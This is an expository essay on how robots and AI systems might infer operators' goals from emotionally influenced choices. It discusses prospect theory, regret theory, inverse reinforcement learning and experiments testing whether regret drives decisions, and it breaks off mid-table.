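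One study, *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory* (de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, 2020), does connect emotion with operators' choices. Participants made decisions with limited time and incomplete information in two robot missions, a search and rescue and a collection of rock samples on Mars. The experiment varied the odds and whether the wording was positive or negative. De Souza and colleagues found that both the wording and participants' "emotional commitment" affected their decisions. They used prospect theory to build a model that predicts an operator's choice, and they describe its accuracy as promising.

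Prospect theory can explain the effect of wording, because wording can move the reference point. For example, an operator with 100 rock samples might have to choose between keeping 50 for certain and an even chance of keeping all or none. If the operator thinks of samples saved, the sure option has a value of 31 and the gamble 24 under the 1992 estimates. The preference reverses if the operator thinks of samples lost, because the sure loss of 50 then feels worse than the gamble.

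The theory has no separate place for emotional commitment, so a modeller can only let it change the parameters or the value of the outcomes. It is hard to know which is right when the two missions are so different. An operator may choose differently when lives are at risk because the situation is more distressing, or because a life is worth more than a rock. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change what operators feel while keeping the outcomes and the odds the same.

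## What does a system get wrong when it infers goals from emotional choices?

A system that tries to learn an operator's goals so that it can pursue them itself must determine whether the operator's extra care in a rescue comes from distress or from the value of the lives at stake, although a system that only predicts what the operator will do can often ignore this distinction.

Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning because the program works backwards from a person's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) explains that engineers infer rewards instead of copying the behaviour because a program can reuse the rewards under conditions that the person never demonstrated. For example, a robot can't learn how to use a better gripper from a record of what a worker did with vases,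 but knowing how much the worker minds a breakage will help.

The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(goals | choices) ∝ P(choices | goals) × P(goals)

To infer a person's goals, the system multiplies how plausible the goals were before it saw any choices by the probability that a person with those goals would make the choices it saw. The human model provides that second probability. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common human models, none of which has an emotion term. One assumes that people choose optimally, another is the noisily rational model, and the third assumes that people seek reward while keeping their actions as random as possible.

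### One worker, three prices for a vase

In the earlier cases, a failed pick carries a loss of 1 for the regretful worker. In case A, where the robot fails one time in ten and help carries a loss of 0.15, the worker calls for help. In case B, where the robot fails eight times in ten and help carries a loss of 0.75, the worker lets the robot try.

A system that doesn't know the failure cost, c, and assumes expected-value choice reads case A as

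0.1 × c > 0.15, so c > 1.5

and case B as

0.8 × c < 0.75, so c < 0.94

No cost satisfies both. Other human models draw different conclusions from the same two choices:

| Human model | From case A | From case B | Costs that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Above 1.5 | Below 0.94 | None |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | Above 1.12 | Below 1.18 | 1.12 to 1.18 |
| Regret theory, with the worker's own Q | Above 0.75 | Below 1.13 | 0.75 to 1.13 |

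Only the regret model's range contains the true cost. Prospect theory gives a consistent answer that is 12% to 18% too high, an error of about $4 or $5 for a $30 vase.

The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, so it can't fail outright. Suppose the two cases appear equally often in the data. If the failure cost is fixed at 1, both choices look like mistakes, and the model can again do no better than a coin toss. If the cost has to be inferred as well, the best fit sets it to zero, the lowest value allowed, and θ to about 2.7. The predicted probability of the worker's choice is then 88% in case B but only 40% in case A. According to this model, the worker doesn't mind breakages at all, prefers not to call for help, and keeps calling in case A by mistake.

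An error in the inferred cost does the most damage when the system applies it somewhere new. In case C, the robot fails half the time and help costs 0.60. At the true cost, the robot option costs 0.50 on average, so it is the better choice. The regretful worker agrees, since paying 0.60 for nothing is a larger regret than failing to save 0.40:

0.5 × Q(−0.60) + 0.5 × Q(0.40) = −0.732 + 0.328 ≈ −0.40

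But an expected-value system with data only from case A estimates that the failure cost is above 1.5 and the robot option's average cost is above 0.75, so it calls for help. For a $30 vase, it spends $18 of the worker's time to avoid an average loss of $15, and the worker didn't want to be called. One could defend the calls in case A as a service to someone who hates regret, but nobody benefits from them in case C.

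### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

It might seem that the system should infer the human model from behaviour too, along with the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

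p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The regretful worker's choices, for example, are compatible with all of these pairs:

| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|
| Intact vases and little time spent helping | Sensibly, except for a tendency to avoid regret |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit that happens to produce these choices |
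| To make exactly these choices, for their own sake | Perfectly |
| Broken vases and as much time spent helping as possible | By the first worker's method, but with every want reversed |

Observing the person more doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. They also use an earlier theorem to show how badly the system can do without knowing the person's reward function. Whatever the system does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could cause.

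Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can also generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs in the second and third rows of the table add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum. The worker who wants broken vases is about as simple as the one who wants intact ones, because adding two minus signs turns one description into the other.

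A realistic pair probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step, a conjecture, with examples rather than a proof, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

In practice, nobody would conclude that the worker wants broken vases. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable. A program needs some of these too. For emotion, the difficulty is choosing between two sensible readings. Avoiding regret may be one of the worker's goals, as Bell held, in which case help in case A is worth choosing. Or it may be a flaw in the worker's planning, in which case a helpful system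 would let the robot try and save 0.05 per pick. The worker's choices are the same under both readings. People also disagree on such questions. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help a system infer their goal when the decision alone is not enough. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls a bet at poker. If she wants money, she calls because her cards are probably better than Bob's. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she calls because his confident manner suggests that he will win. An observer who could see whether she was weighing the cards or Bob's manner could tell which of these opposite goals she had. Evidence that an operator is afraid, or is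 thinking about a possible regret, might help a system in the same way, but the system would still need an assumption about what that evidence means.

### Which errors in the human model are harmless?

A system can infer the right goals even when its human model is wrong. Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same best behaviour or, on a stricter standard, if they rank all possible behaviours in the same order. An error in the human model is harmless if the system still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. They prove that this happens exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would under some equivalent reward function.

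Suppose a system sets the rationality coefficient θ to 1 when the operator's is really 2. An operator with θ = 2 behaves just like one with θ = 1 and every cost doubled, because the noisily rational formula contains only the product of θ and the reward. If the system infers both the cost of help and the cost of failure, it will therefore infer double the true value of each. This error is harmless because doubling every cost doesn't change which option has the lower cost. But if the system uses a fixed cost for help and infers only the failure cost, the failure cost it infers will be wrong relative to the cost of help.

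The regretful worker fails the test. If a system assumes that the worker chooses optimally in case A, the rewards it infers must make help the best option there. The robot is the better option under the worker's true rewards, so the two sets of rewards can't be equivalent. The same is true of any emotion that reliably leads people to choose what is worse by their own goals, unless the emotion counts as one of those goals. This holds even with unlimited data, so watching the worker for longer wouldn't correct the mistake.

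A designer also needs to know how much damage a small error in the human model can do. Hong and colleagues first show that the damage can be great. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data. An adversary could do this, but a real bias seems unlikely to.

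Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/k) × average error in the human model

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between actual and assumed behaviour. The constant k reflects how sharply the probability of the person's choices changes with the rewards. Because the formula squares the distance between the inferred and true rewards, a designer has to cut the model error to a quarter to halve the upper limit on that distance. They write that improving the human model will steadily improve the inferred rewards, but a lower limit on the error doesn't rule out that a particular improvement makes them worse.

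The guarantee requires the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against the rewards, to curve downwards everywhere. A noisy version of the regretful worker doesn't meet this condition. As the failure cost rises, the cubic term in Q makes help more attractive at an increasing rate, so the curve bends upwards over part of the range. Inference may still work for this worker, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

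### Tests with temptation, short sight and gravity

Three sets of experiments examine what happens when people have biases that the system does or doesn't represent. None of them tests emotion directly.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A system could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the later reward is worth only $55 to them today. The preference reverses when both rewards are 30 days further away, because $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 to them today and $110 after 31 days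 is worth $3.44.

In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A system that allows for temptation can infer that both prefer the café, and that Beth foresaw the temptation while Alice didn't. It also considers explanations that involve false beliefs. For example, Beth may have headed for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

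Evans and colleagues compared their program with people in three experiments:

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Rate explanations of the two walks, knowing that the walker prefers the café | Giving in to temptation and avoiding it got the highest ratings |
| 31 and 40 | Explain one of the walks in their own words, with no background | People and program agreed on the three leading explanations; false beliefs and simple preference came ahead of temptation |
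| 50 | Infer a preference after two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café | 54% said the café; the program gave it a 59% chance |

The third result is the most relevant, because a system that assumes noisy rationality infers a preference for doughnuts from the same three visits. But the reported margin of error is 7 points either way, so the 54% could be an even split. The result still shows that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. The experiments also use human judgement as the standard of accuracy, although Alice is imaginary and nobody knows what she really wants. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

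In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this difficulty by simulating people whose true rewards they knew. They gave the simulated people one bias at a time, such as noise, optimism, pessimism, loss aversion or one of several kinds of short-sightedness. In each of 20 random environments, a program used up to 30 actions to calculate the probability that each of 64 possible sets of rewards was the true one.

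When the program knew a person's bias, it could often infer an irrational person's goals more accurately than a rational person's. Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that improved the inference. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about their goals. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little but tries to overtake off the road if it matters a lot. With four possible sets of rewards, the program's average score for the far-sighted driver was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a blind guess. For the short-sighted driver it was 0.690, equivalent to giving the right answer a 50% chance.

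The same is true of the warehouse cases. A worker who follows expected value lets the robot try in case A and calls for help in case B, which places the failure cost between 0.94 and 1.5. If the system knows Q, the regretful worker's two choices place the cost between 0.75 and 1.13, a range about a third narrower.

That condition matters because when Chan and colleagues had the program assume noisy rationality in people with other biases, the results could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The program infers that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one, much as the expected-value system in case A infers that the vase must be expensive.

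However, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough for the program to do much better than it did by assuming noisy rationality. This also holds for the regretful worker. If the system halves the cubic term in Q, the two choices imply a cost between 0.86 and 1.08, and if it doubles the term, between 0.66 and 1.17. Both ranges contain the true cost, so a system could probably tolerate the measurement errors in Jiang and Wang's method if regret is the right type of bias.

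Pessimism is the bias on the list that most resembles fear, but Chan and colleagues represent it only as an increase in the probability of bad outcomes. Their findings show how much the inference can depend on the human model, but they don't show how emotions affect it.

Hong and colleagues added some evidence from real people, after first testing simulated demonstrators in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated biases included short-sightedness, mistaken ideas about how actions affect the world, and inexperience. Smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred rewards.

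Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and the program had to infer the landing pad's position from their flights. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained another program to imitate all ten players and built a series of human models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play. The inferred position got closer to the real one as the share of imitation increased.

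This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve human models, but the test was easy. The researchers already had an imitation of the players to mix in, so every model in the series moved directly toward the right answer. A designer who adds a regret term to a model of a frightened worker has no such imitation to guide the change, and could make the inference worse.

### What language models assume about people

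A language model that assists an operator also has to infer goals from choices, using whatever model of people it picked up in training. Liu and colleagues tested language models' predictions of people's choices in 9,831 gambles against the choices people actually made. The more capable models of 2024 predicted more rational choices. With step-by-step reasoning, the predictions of Llama-3-8B, a small model, had a correlation of 0.57 with the expected-value rule, while GPT-4o's had 0.94. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices also fell, from 0.61 to 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

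Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 expected people to avoid regret or disappointment, by fitting 18 theories of choice to the predictions it made without reasoning. Adding regret to expected value reduced the error only from 0.161 to 0.159. Expected utility and prospect theory had errors of 0.114, and the versions of regret and disappointment theory built on expected utility had errors of 0.123. The best fit combined several theories and suggested that GPT-4 usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them. It gave no indication that GPT-4 attributed regret to anyone.

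The test of inference used 47 decisions in which someone chose between bundles of items. The models ranked the decisions by how strongly each showed a preference for a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with a rational model's when the items were sweets, but 0.74 with the closest rational model's when they were electric shocks. The correlation for people's rankings also fell, from 0.98 to 0.93. Liu and colleagues describe the version with shocks as harder, which may explain the change. Fear seems a less likely explanation, because the participants were only judging someone else's decisions.

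People assumed near-perfect rationality in this task, which seems to conflict with Evans and colleagues' finding that people readily explained a walk by temptation. This may be because a walk that heads for a café and ends in a doughnut shop suggests a change of mind, whereas a choice between bundles gives no hint of one. The call for help in case A looks more like the choice between bundles, so a language model or a human supervisor could easily overlook the regret behind it.

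These results concern models from 2024, and newer ones may make different assumptions about people. Bini and colleagues report that advanced large models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. But a model can reason correctly about probability and still predict that people won't, so this finding doesn't show what newer models would infer from a worker's decisions.

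### Can better feedback replace an emotion model?

A designer could object that the problem in case A comes from limited data. If the system had a wider range of observations, or asked the worker a few questions, it might find the right cost without representing emotion.

Varied situations do help. Here are three workers who all call for help in case A:

| Worker | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
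| Failure really costs 2, follows expected value | Human | Human | Human |
| Failure costs 1, pessimistic | Human | Human | Human |
| Failure costs 1, regretful | Human | Robot | Robot |

The pessimist follows the formula of Chan and colleagues, at a strength that makes a 10% chance of failure count as 23%. Case B is enough to identify the regretful worker. To tell the other two apart, the system would have to learn how much each would pay for help at different failure rates. The first worker would always pay up to twice the failure rate, while the pessimist would pay up to 2.3 times the rate in case A but only 1.1 times in case B.

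This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the comparison relies on assumptions that the behaviour can't confirm. It assumes that there are only three kinds of worker and that a broken vase is equally bad for each of them in every case. Those assumptions are reasonable for a warehouse, and neither is about emotion.

Asking what the vase costs is even more direct. If the system learns from the worker or the price list that it costs $30, it no longer has to infer the cost and can use the observed choices to learn how the worker responds to risk. It could use a curve that gives each failure rate a weight, as prospect theory does. A weight above 0.15 for a 10% chance of failure and below 0.75 for an 80% chance reproduces both choices at the true cost.

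Even without the price, the prospect-theory system from the first table gets case C right. It estimates the failure cost at no more than 1.18, so the robot option costs at most 0.59 on average and the system doesn't call. So the objection seems largely correct for a fixed task with known prices.

People's answers to questions about their goals can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Chan and colleagues point out that biases may affect what people report about their goals as well as what they do. A worker who has just seen a vase break might name a higher figure than usual for the cost of a breakage. The question also has to be specific, because a worker asked what a breakage costs may give the price of the vase, but if asked how much they would pay to prevent one, they may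 add an amount for the dread they feel.

A curve fitted to past choices also tends to fail when there is a change in the circumstances that produced the emotion. For example, if the warehouse stops showing whether the robot would have succeeded, a worker who feels regret but no rejoicing switches to human help in case B. A system with a regret term could predict the switch. One that has learned only weights for failure rates would keep sending the robot until it had new observations.

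## Can experiments show that regret, and not something else, drives a choice?

The case for a regret term assumes that regret caused the worker's choices. Researchers can observe choices but must infer the emotion behind them, and several theories may fit the same data. The worker who calls for help in case A and lets the robot try in case B may be avoiding regret, but attention, probability weighting or disappointment could lead to the same choices.

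"Regret matters" can mean that people feel regret, that they choose differently because they expect to feel it, or that regret theory has the right formula, with a convex Q that gives large differences extra weight. These claims need separate evidence because people may feel regret without letting it affect their choices, or try to avoid regret without giving large differences extra weight. If a robot only has to predict choices under familiar conditions, the formula needs to be accurate, but regret need not be the cause of those choices.

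### Patients who did not seem to feel regret

If expected regret changes choices, people who don't feel regret should choose differently. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, with 18 healthy people and with three patients whose damage was elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

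Participants chose repeatedly between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two sectors that won or lost either 50 or 200 French francs, and the size of a sector showed its probability. In some blocks of trials, participants saw only where the arrow stopped on the wheel they had chosen, while in others they saw the result of both wheels. After each trial, they rated how they felt from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

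Healthy participants felt very bad about losing 50 francs when the wheel they rejected would have won them 200, but roughly neutral about the same loss when the rejected wheel would have lost them more. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the rejected wheel would have paid 200. Missing 200 francs on the rejected wheel also felt worse than missing 200 on their own wheel. The missed amount is the same in both cases, so this comparison helps separate regret from disappointment.

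The orbitofrontal patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the result of the rejected wheel did not affect their ratings. The three patients with other frontal damage responded much like healthy people. The scale measured sadness and happiness rather than regret itself, so Camille and colleagues inferred regret from the pattern of ratings. Still, it is hard to explain why the rejected wheel's result would affect ratings so much without something like regret.

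To see whether regret also affected choices, they fitted a model in which the chance of choosing wheel 1 depends on expected value, anticipated disappointment and anticipated regret. With x for a wheel's higher outcome and y for its lower one, the regret term is

r = |y₂ − x₁| − |y₁ − x₂|

The first part of r is how far wheel 2 could fall short of wheel 1, and the second is how far wheel 1 could fall short of wheel 2. Suppose wheel 1 pays 50 or −50 francs and wheel 2 pays 200 or −50. Choosing wheel 2 could leave a person 100 francs behind, while choosing wheel 1 could leave them 250 behind, so r is 100 − 250 = −150, which counts against wheel 1.

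| Coefficient in the model | Healthy participants | Orbitofrontal patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0260 (p < .001) | 0.0230 (p < .001) |
| Anticipated regret | 0.0080 (p < .001) | 0.0020 (p = .34) |
| Anticipated disappointment | −0.0019 (p = .41) | −0.0030 (p = .33) |

Both groups responded to expected value to a similar degree. For healthy participants, avoiding 150 francs of possible regret was worth about 46 francs of expected value. The patients' regret coefficient is not significant, but this could reflect the small number of patients. A rough comparison of the two regret coefficients gives z ≈ 2.3, so the groups probably did weigh regret differently.

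This is better evidence that regret affects choice than choices alone could provide, since the people who reported no regret also did little to avoid it. However, the brain damage seems to have affected more than regret, because the patients also showed weaker signs of disappointment than healthy people. Camille and colleagues describe regret as the product of counterfactual thinking, in which a person compares what happened with what might have happened. Damage to that ability would also stop a person from using the comparison unemotionally. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter checked that patients had registered the outcome of each gamble.

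Healthy participants gained about 367 francs on average, and the patients lost 110. Camille and colleagues designed the gambles so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often on average. Regret may be less helpful in other settings, so these results don't show that it generally improves decisions.

The study also provides little evidence about the formula in regret theory. The study's regret term ignores the odds and counts every franc equally, but regret theory does neither. The healthy participants' choices are therefore evidence that regret affects choice, but not that Q is convex.

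### Brain activity and hidden outcomes

In *Regret and its avoidance*, Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) scanned participants' brains during a similar task to look for signs of regret before a choice. Participants selected one of two gambles and then learned what the other would have paid. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and two other regions increased with regret. As the experiment went on, participants avoided regret more, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The same pattern of activity appeared again just before participants chose.

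Coricelli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the same brain circuits produce regret and its anticipation. The timing fits that account well, but the scans cannot show that the activity was regret. Camille and colleagues point out that the orbitofrontal cortex also responds when people evaluate and compare rewards. People do this before any choice between gambles.

Hiding the result of the rejected option is a less invasive way to reduce regret. In the wheel experiment, healthy participants earned about 297 francs in the blocks that showed both results and 69 in the blocks that showed only their own. The patients' earnings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of block. This fits the idea that healthy participants learned from regret, but seeing both results also gave them more information, which could have improved their later choices without any emotion. The patients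 saw the same information and did not benefit, which counts against the information explanation unless their damage had also made it harder to learn from the results.

In a cleaner test, the experimenter would tell operators in advance whether they will see the outcome of the option they didn't choose, and would keep the odds and costs the same. The experimenter could then check whether operators switch to human help in case B, as regret without rejoicing predicts.

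### How listing an outcome twice can imitate regret

Early experiments seemed to confirm that the pairing of outcomes affects choices, as regret theory predicts, but they often changed the display along with the pairing.

Suppose one screen shows the worker a 20% chance that the robot will break a vase. Another lists a 10% chance that the vase will break because the grip slips, and a 10% chance that it will break because the arm hits the shelf. The total risk is the same. But if the worker weights each line separately, each 10% chance counts as 17% under the 1992 estimates from prospect theory. The two lines together then count as 34%, whereas a single 20% chance counts as 26%. Researchers use the term event-splitting for this effect, in which an outcome gains weight because it appears as two events. Humphrey (1998) explains in *Non-transitive Choice* that standard prospect theory avoids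 the effect by assuming that people first add up the probabilities of identical outcomes.

A pair of lotteries from the research of Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden shows how this can interfere with a test of regret. One ticket has a 45% chance of winning 11 and the other a 55% chance of winning 7. A number from 1 to 100 decides both. In the first version, the tickets never win together:

| | 1–45 | 46–100 |
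|---|---|---|
| First ticket | 11 | 0 |
| Second ticket | 0 | 7 |

In the second version, they often do:

| | 1–45 | 46–55 | 56–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ticket | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Regret theory predicts that the first ticket is less attractive in the second version, because winning 11 no longer means avoiding a zero. But the second version also lists the prize of 7 twice. If people weight each listing separately, the prize's total weight rises from 45% to 58%, which makes the second ticket more attractive even if regret plays no part. A shift towards the second ticket could therefore come from either regret or the double listing.

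Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested the two effects separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*. They concluded that event-splitting was largely responsible for the pairing effects in earlier experiments. This is a notable concession because Sugden helped found regret theory and the earlier experiments included their own.

Their result weakens the earlier evidence, but it does not prove that pairing has no effect. With the invented Q from the warehouse, and 11 as one unit, the first ticket's net advantage falls from +1.33 to +0.08. This person chooses the first ticket both times, so an experimenter who looks only at choices would miss this large drop. Loewenfeld (2024) points out in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* that a strong preference for one option can hide an effect of pairing. He also notes that, after the control, Starmer and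 Sugden still saw a tendency in the direction regret theory predicts, although it was not statistically significant.

The same problem affected newer research on salience theory, the attention-based alternative to regret theory. In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) re-examined two kinds of choices that researchers had used to support salience theory. After controlling for event-splitting, they found no consistent effect of pairing. Because the two theories are closely related, this result also removes some apparent support for regret theory.

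### Do people really choose in circles?

Humphrey's experiment tested whether people have the circular preferences that a convex Q can produce. It used sets of three options such as these:

| Option | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | 30% |
| B | £8 | 60% |
| C | £4 | 100% |

Regret theory allows a person to choose B over A, C over B and A over C, but it does not allow the same cycle in reverse. In experiments from 1989 and 1991, Graham Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found more cycles in the direction the theory allows than in the other. But B's £8 prize was shown as two events beside A and as one event beside C. This could have made B look better beside A than beside C, producing two of the three choices in the cycle, B over A and C over B.

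Starmer and Sugden repeated the test, listing each prize equally often in every question where it appeared. Humphrey reports that the circles still appeared. For the options in the table, 11.1% of participants chose in the direction regret theory predicts and 3.3% in the other. With the original display, the figures were 12.2% and 2.2%. Humphrey doubted that this ruled out event-splitting, because different people saw the two displays and the groups answered even identical questions differently. One group may have been more cautious, which could have hidden an effect of the display.

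He therefore gave all the versions to the same 80 people, using three sets of prizes and probabilities. Added up across the sets, his results are:

| Display | Circles in regret theory's direction | Circles in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle prize split in one question only | 39 of 240 | 4 of 240 |
| Event-splitting controlled | 51 of 480 | 3 of 480 |

The difference between the directions was significant in eight of his nine tests, including five of the six that controlled for event-splitting. Increasing the prizes by 75% had little effect. A ratio of 51 to 3 is still striking, even though the nine tests are not fully independent because they share participants and some questions.

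Mistakes alone could produce some imbalance. The most common pattern in Humphrey's data was to prefer C to B and B to A, which is consistent. Someone with these preferences who accidentally chooses A over C completes a circle in regret theory's direction. If people made mistakes equally often on every question, the other patterns in his controlled tests would imply about two circles in that direction for every one in the other, but Humphrey found 17. Simple random error therefore does not explain this result, though mistakes may be more common on some questions or among some people.

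Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) designed a more demanding test in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*. Because tastes differ, a fixed set of prizes might lead only a few people to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They therefore measured how each of 54 students valued money and how much extra weight the student gave to large differences. They then used those measurements to build 14 sets of three options that should make that student choose in circles.

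The measurement produced a series of amounts that were equally far apart in value to the student. On average, these were about €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. With the average amounts, one set looks like this, with each event equally likely:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €76 | €76 | €46 |
| Option B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| Option C | €61 | €61 | €76 |

A is two steps better than B in the first event and one step worse in each of the others, so a student with a convex Q chooses A over B. For the same reason, the student chooses B over C and C over A, as with the three robots whose costs formed a cycle.

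Baillon and colleagues excluded four students whose answers in the measurement stage were too inconsistent. Of the other 50, 35 had a convex function. Yet circles were rare. In any one set, between 6% and 20% of students chose in a circle. Averaged over the 14 sets, 4.0% chose in a circle in the direction that a convex function predicts, and 6.4% in the opposite direction. In simulations of people who followed regret theory but made errors, the share of circles always exceeded 25% and was about 50% under realistic assumptions.

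Regret theory did slightly better among students whose functions were clearly curved. Those with more convex functions produced more of the predicted circles, but none of them produced more than three in 14 sets. Baillon and colleagues also found that prospect theory, which does not allow circles, predicted choices better than regret theory.

The two experiments' results may differ because Humphrey's options trade a larger prize against a smaller chance. People's choices could form a circle if they compared prizes in one question and chances in the next. Baillon and colleagues discuss such theories, in which people pay little attention to differences that seem small. In their sets, both options in a question had the same three probabilities, which made this switch less likely. If this explanation is correct, Humphrey's circles are real but need not come from regret.

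The later study also raises a concern about the Clemson team's approach, which learns Q from one series of choices and uses it to make others. Most of the students had a convex function in the measurement stage, but it predicted their choices in the next part of the same session poorly. Loewenfeld suspects that the measurement was unreliable, because each answer set the amounts in later questions and students could gain by overstating their answers. Baillon and colleagues checked for overstatement by repeating the first measurement at the end and found no sign of it.

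### Same prizes, same odds, different pairing

To give even a weak effect of pairing a chance to appear, an experimenter can offer two options with identical prizes and probabilities. Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng did this in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026). An earlier version in Loewenfeld's thesis includes the following choice, in which a wheel of fortune makes the three states equally likely:

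| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 101 | 53 |

Expected utility and prospect theory treat the options as equal, because each has a one-in-three chance of paying 101, 53 or 0. Under regret theory, Option 1 is better, because it pays 101 more than the other option in one state and only 48 and 53 less in the others. The options are otherwise equal, so nothing else about them can offset this preference.

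Participants leaned the other way:

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the option that regret theory favours |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, students | 289 | 48.1% |
| First online experiment | 145 | 45.1% |
| Second online experiment | 158 | 39.0% |

Someone with no preference would choose each option half the time. The laboratory result is too close to 50% to be conclusive, but both online results are significantly below it.

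The second online experiment also tested whether people would give up money for this preference, by adding a small bonus to every prize of one option. Participants chose the inferior option, the one without the bonus, 15.2% of the time when the bonus went to the option that is better in most states, and 27.1% of the time when it went to the option that regret theory favours.

Most participants showed no effect of pairing. About 17% consistently preferred the option that usually did better, and their choices accounted for much of the overall pattern. The analysis found no group that behaved as regret theory predicts. To fit the choices of the 17%, Q would have to be concave, meaning that large differences count less than proportionally. In the warehouse, a convex Q would move a robot's predictions for these people in the wrong direction.

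The screen layout also contributed. In one version, Loewenfeld and Zheng placed unequal amounts above each other although the two options always paid the same, so there was nothing to regret. Judging by the columns, participants still chose the option that regret theory would favour 46.1% of the time. In another version, each column showed equal amounts, so participants had to work out which amounts belonged to the same state, and the figure was 43.3%. Visual comparison therefore seems to explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it. A study that displays differences between outcomes prominently, as Jiang and Wang's did when measuring Q, may partly measure how people read a table.

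Loewenfeld and Zheng also varied when participants learned the result. Immediate feedback changed the share of choices by only about half a percentage point in the laboratory and in the first online experiment, although psychologists have argued that people act to avoid regret mainly when they expect to learn the outcome soon. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect was −3.7 to +2.4 percentage points. This is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect of timing, but this comparison does not test what happens when people never learn the forgone outcome.

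### Avoiding large regrets or frequent ones

The minority's choices go against regret theory, but they could still come from regret. In the example above, Option 2 is better in two of the three states. Someone who chooses it is less likely to regret the choice, but will regret it more if the other option turns out better. A person may choose it because they want to be wrong as seldom as possible.

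The feedback experiment offers tentative evidence that regret drives choices. Participants who said they would feel strong regret about a hypothetical investment moved further from regret theory's prediction when they expected immediate feedback. If they were trying to avoid regret, they seem to have cared about how often they would feel it. Loewenfeld treats this exploratory finding as suggestive, and it needs a separate test.

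In the warehouse, the two ways of avoiding regret lead to opposite choices. In case A, a worker who steps in has a 90% chance of learning that the robot would have succeeded, while letting the robot try has a 10% chance of causing regret. In case B, letting the robot try causes regret 80% of the time, and stepping in causes it 20% of the time.

| The worker wants to | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
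| Minimise average cost | Robot | Human |
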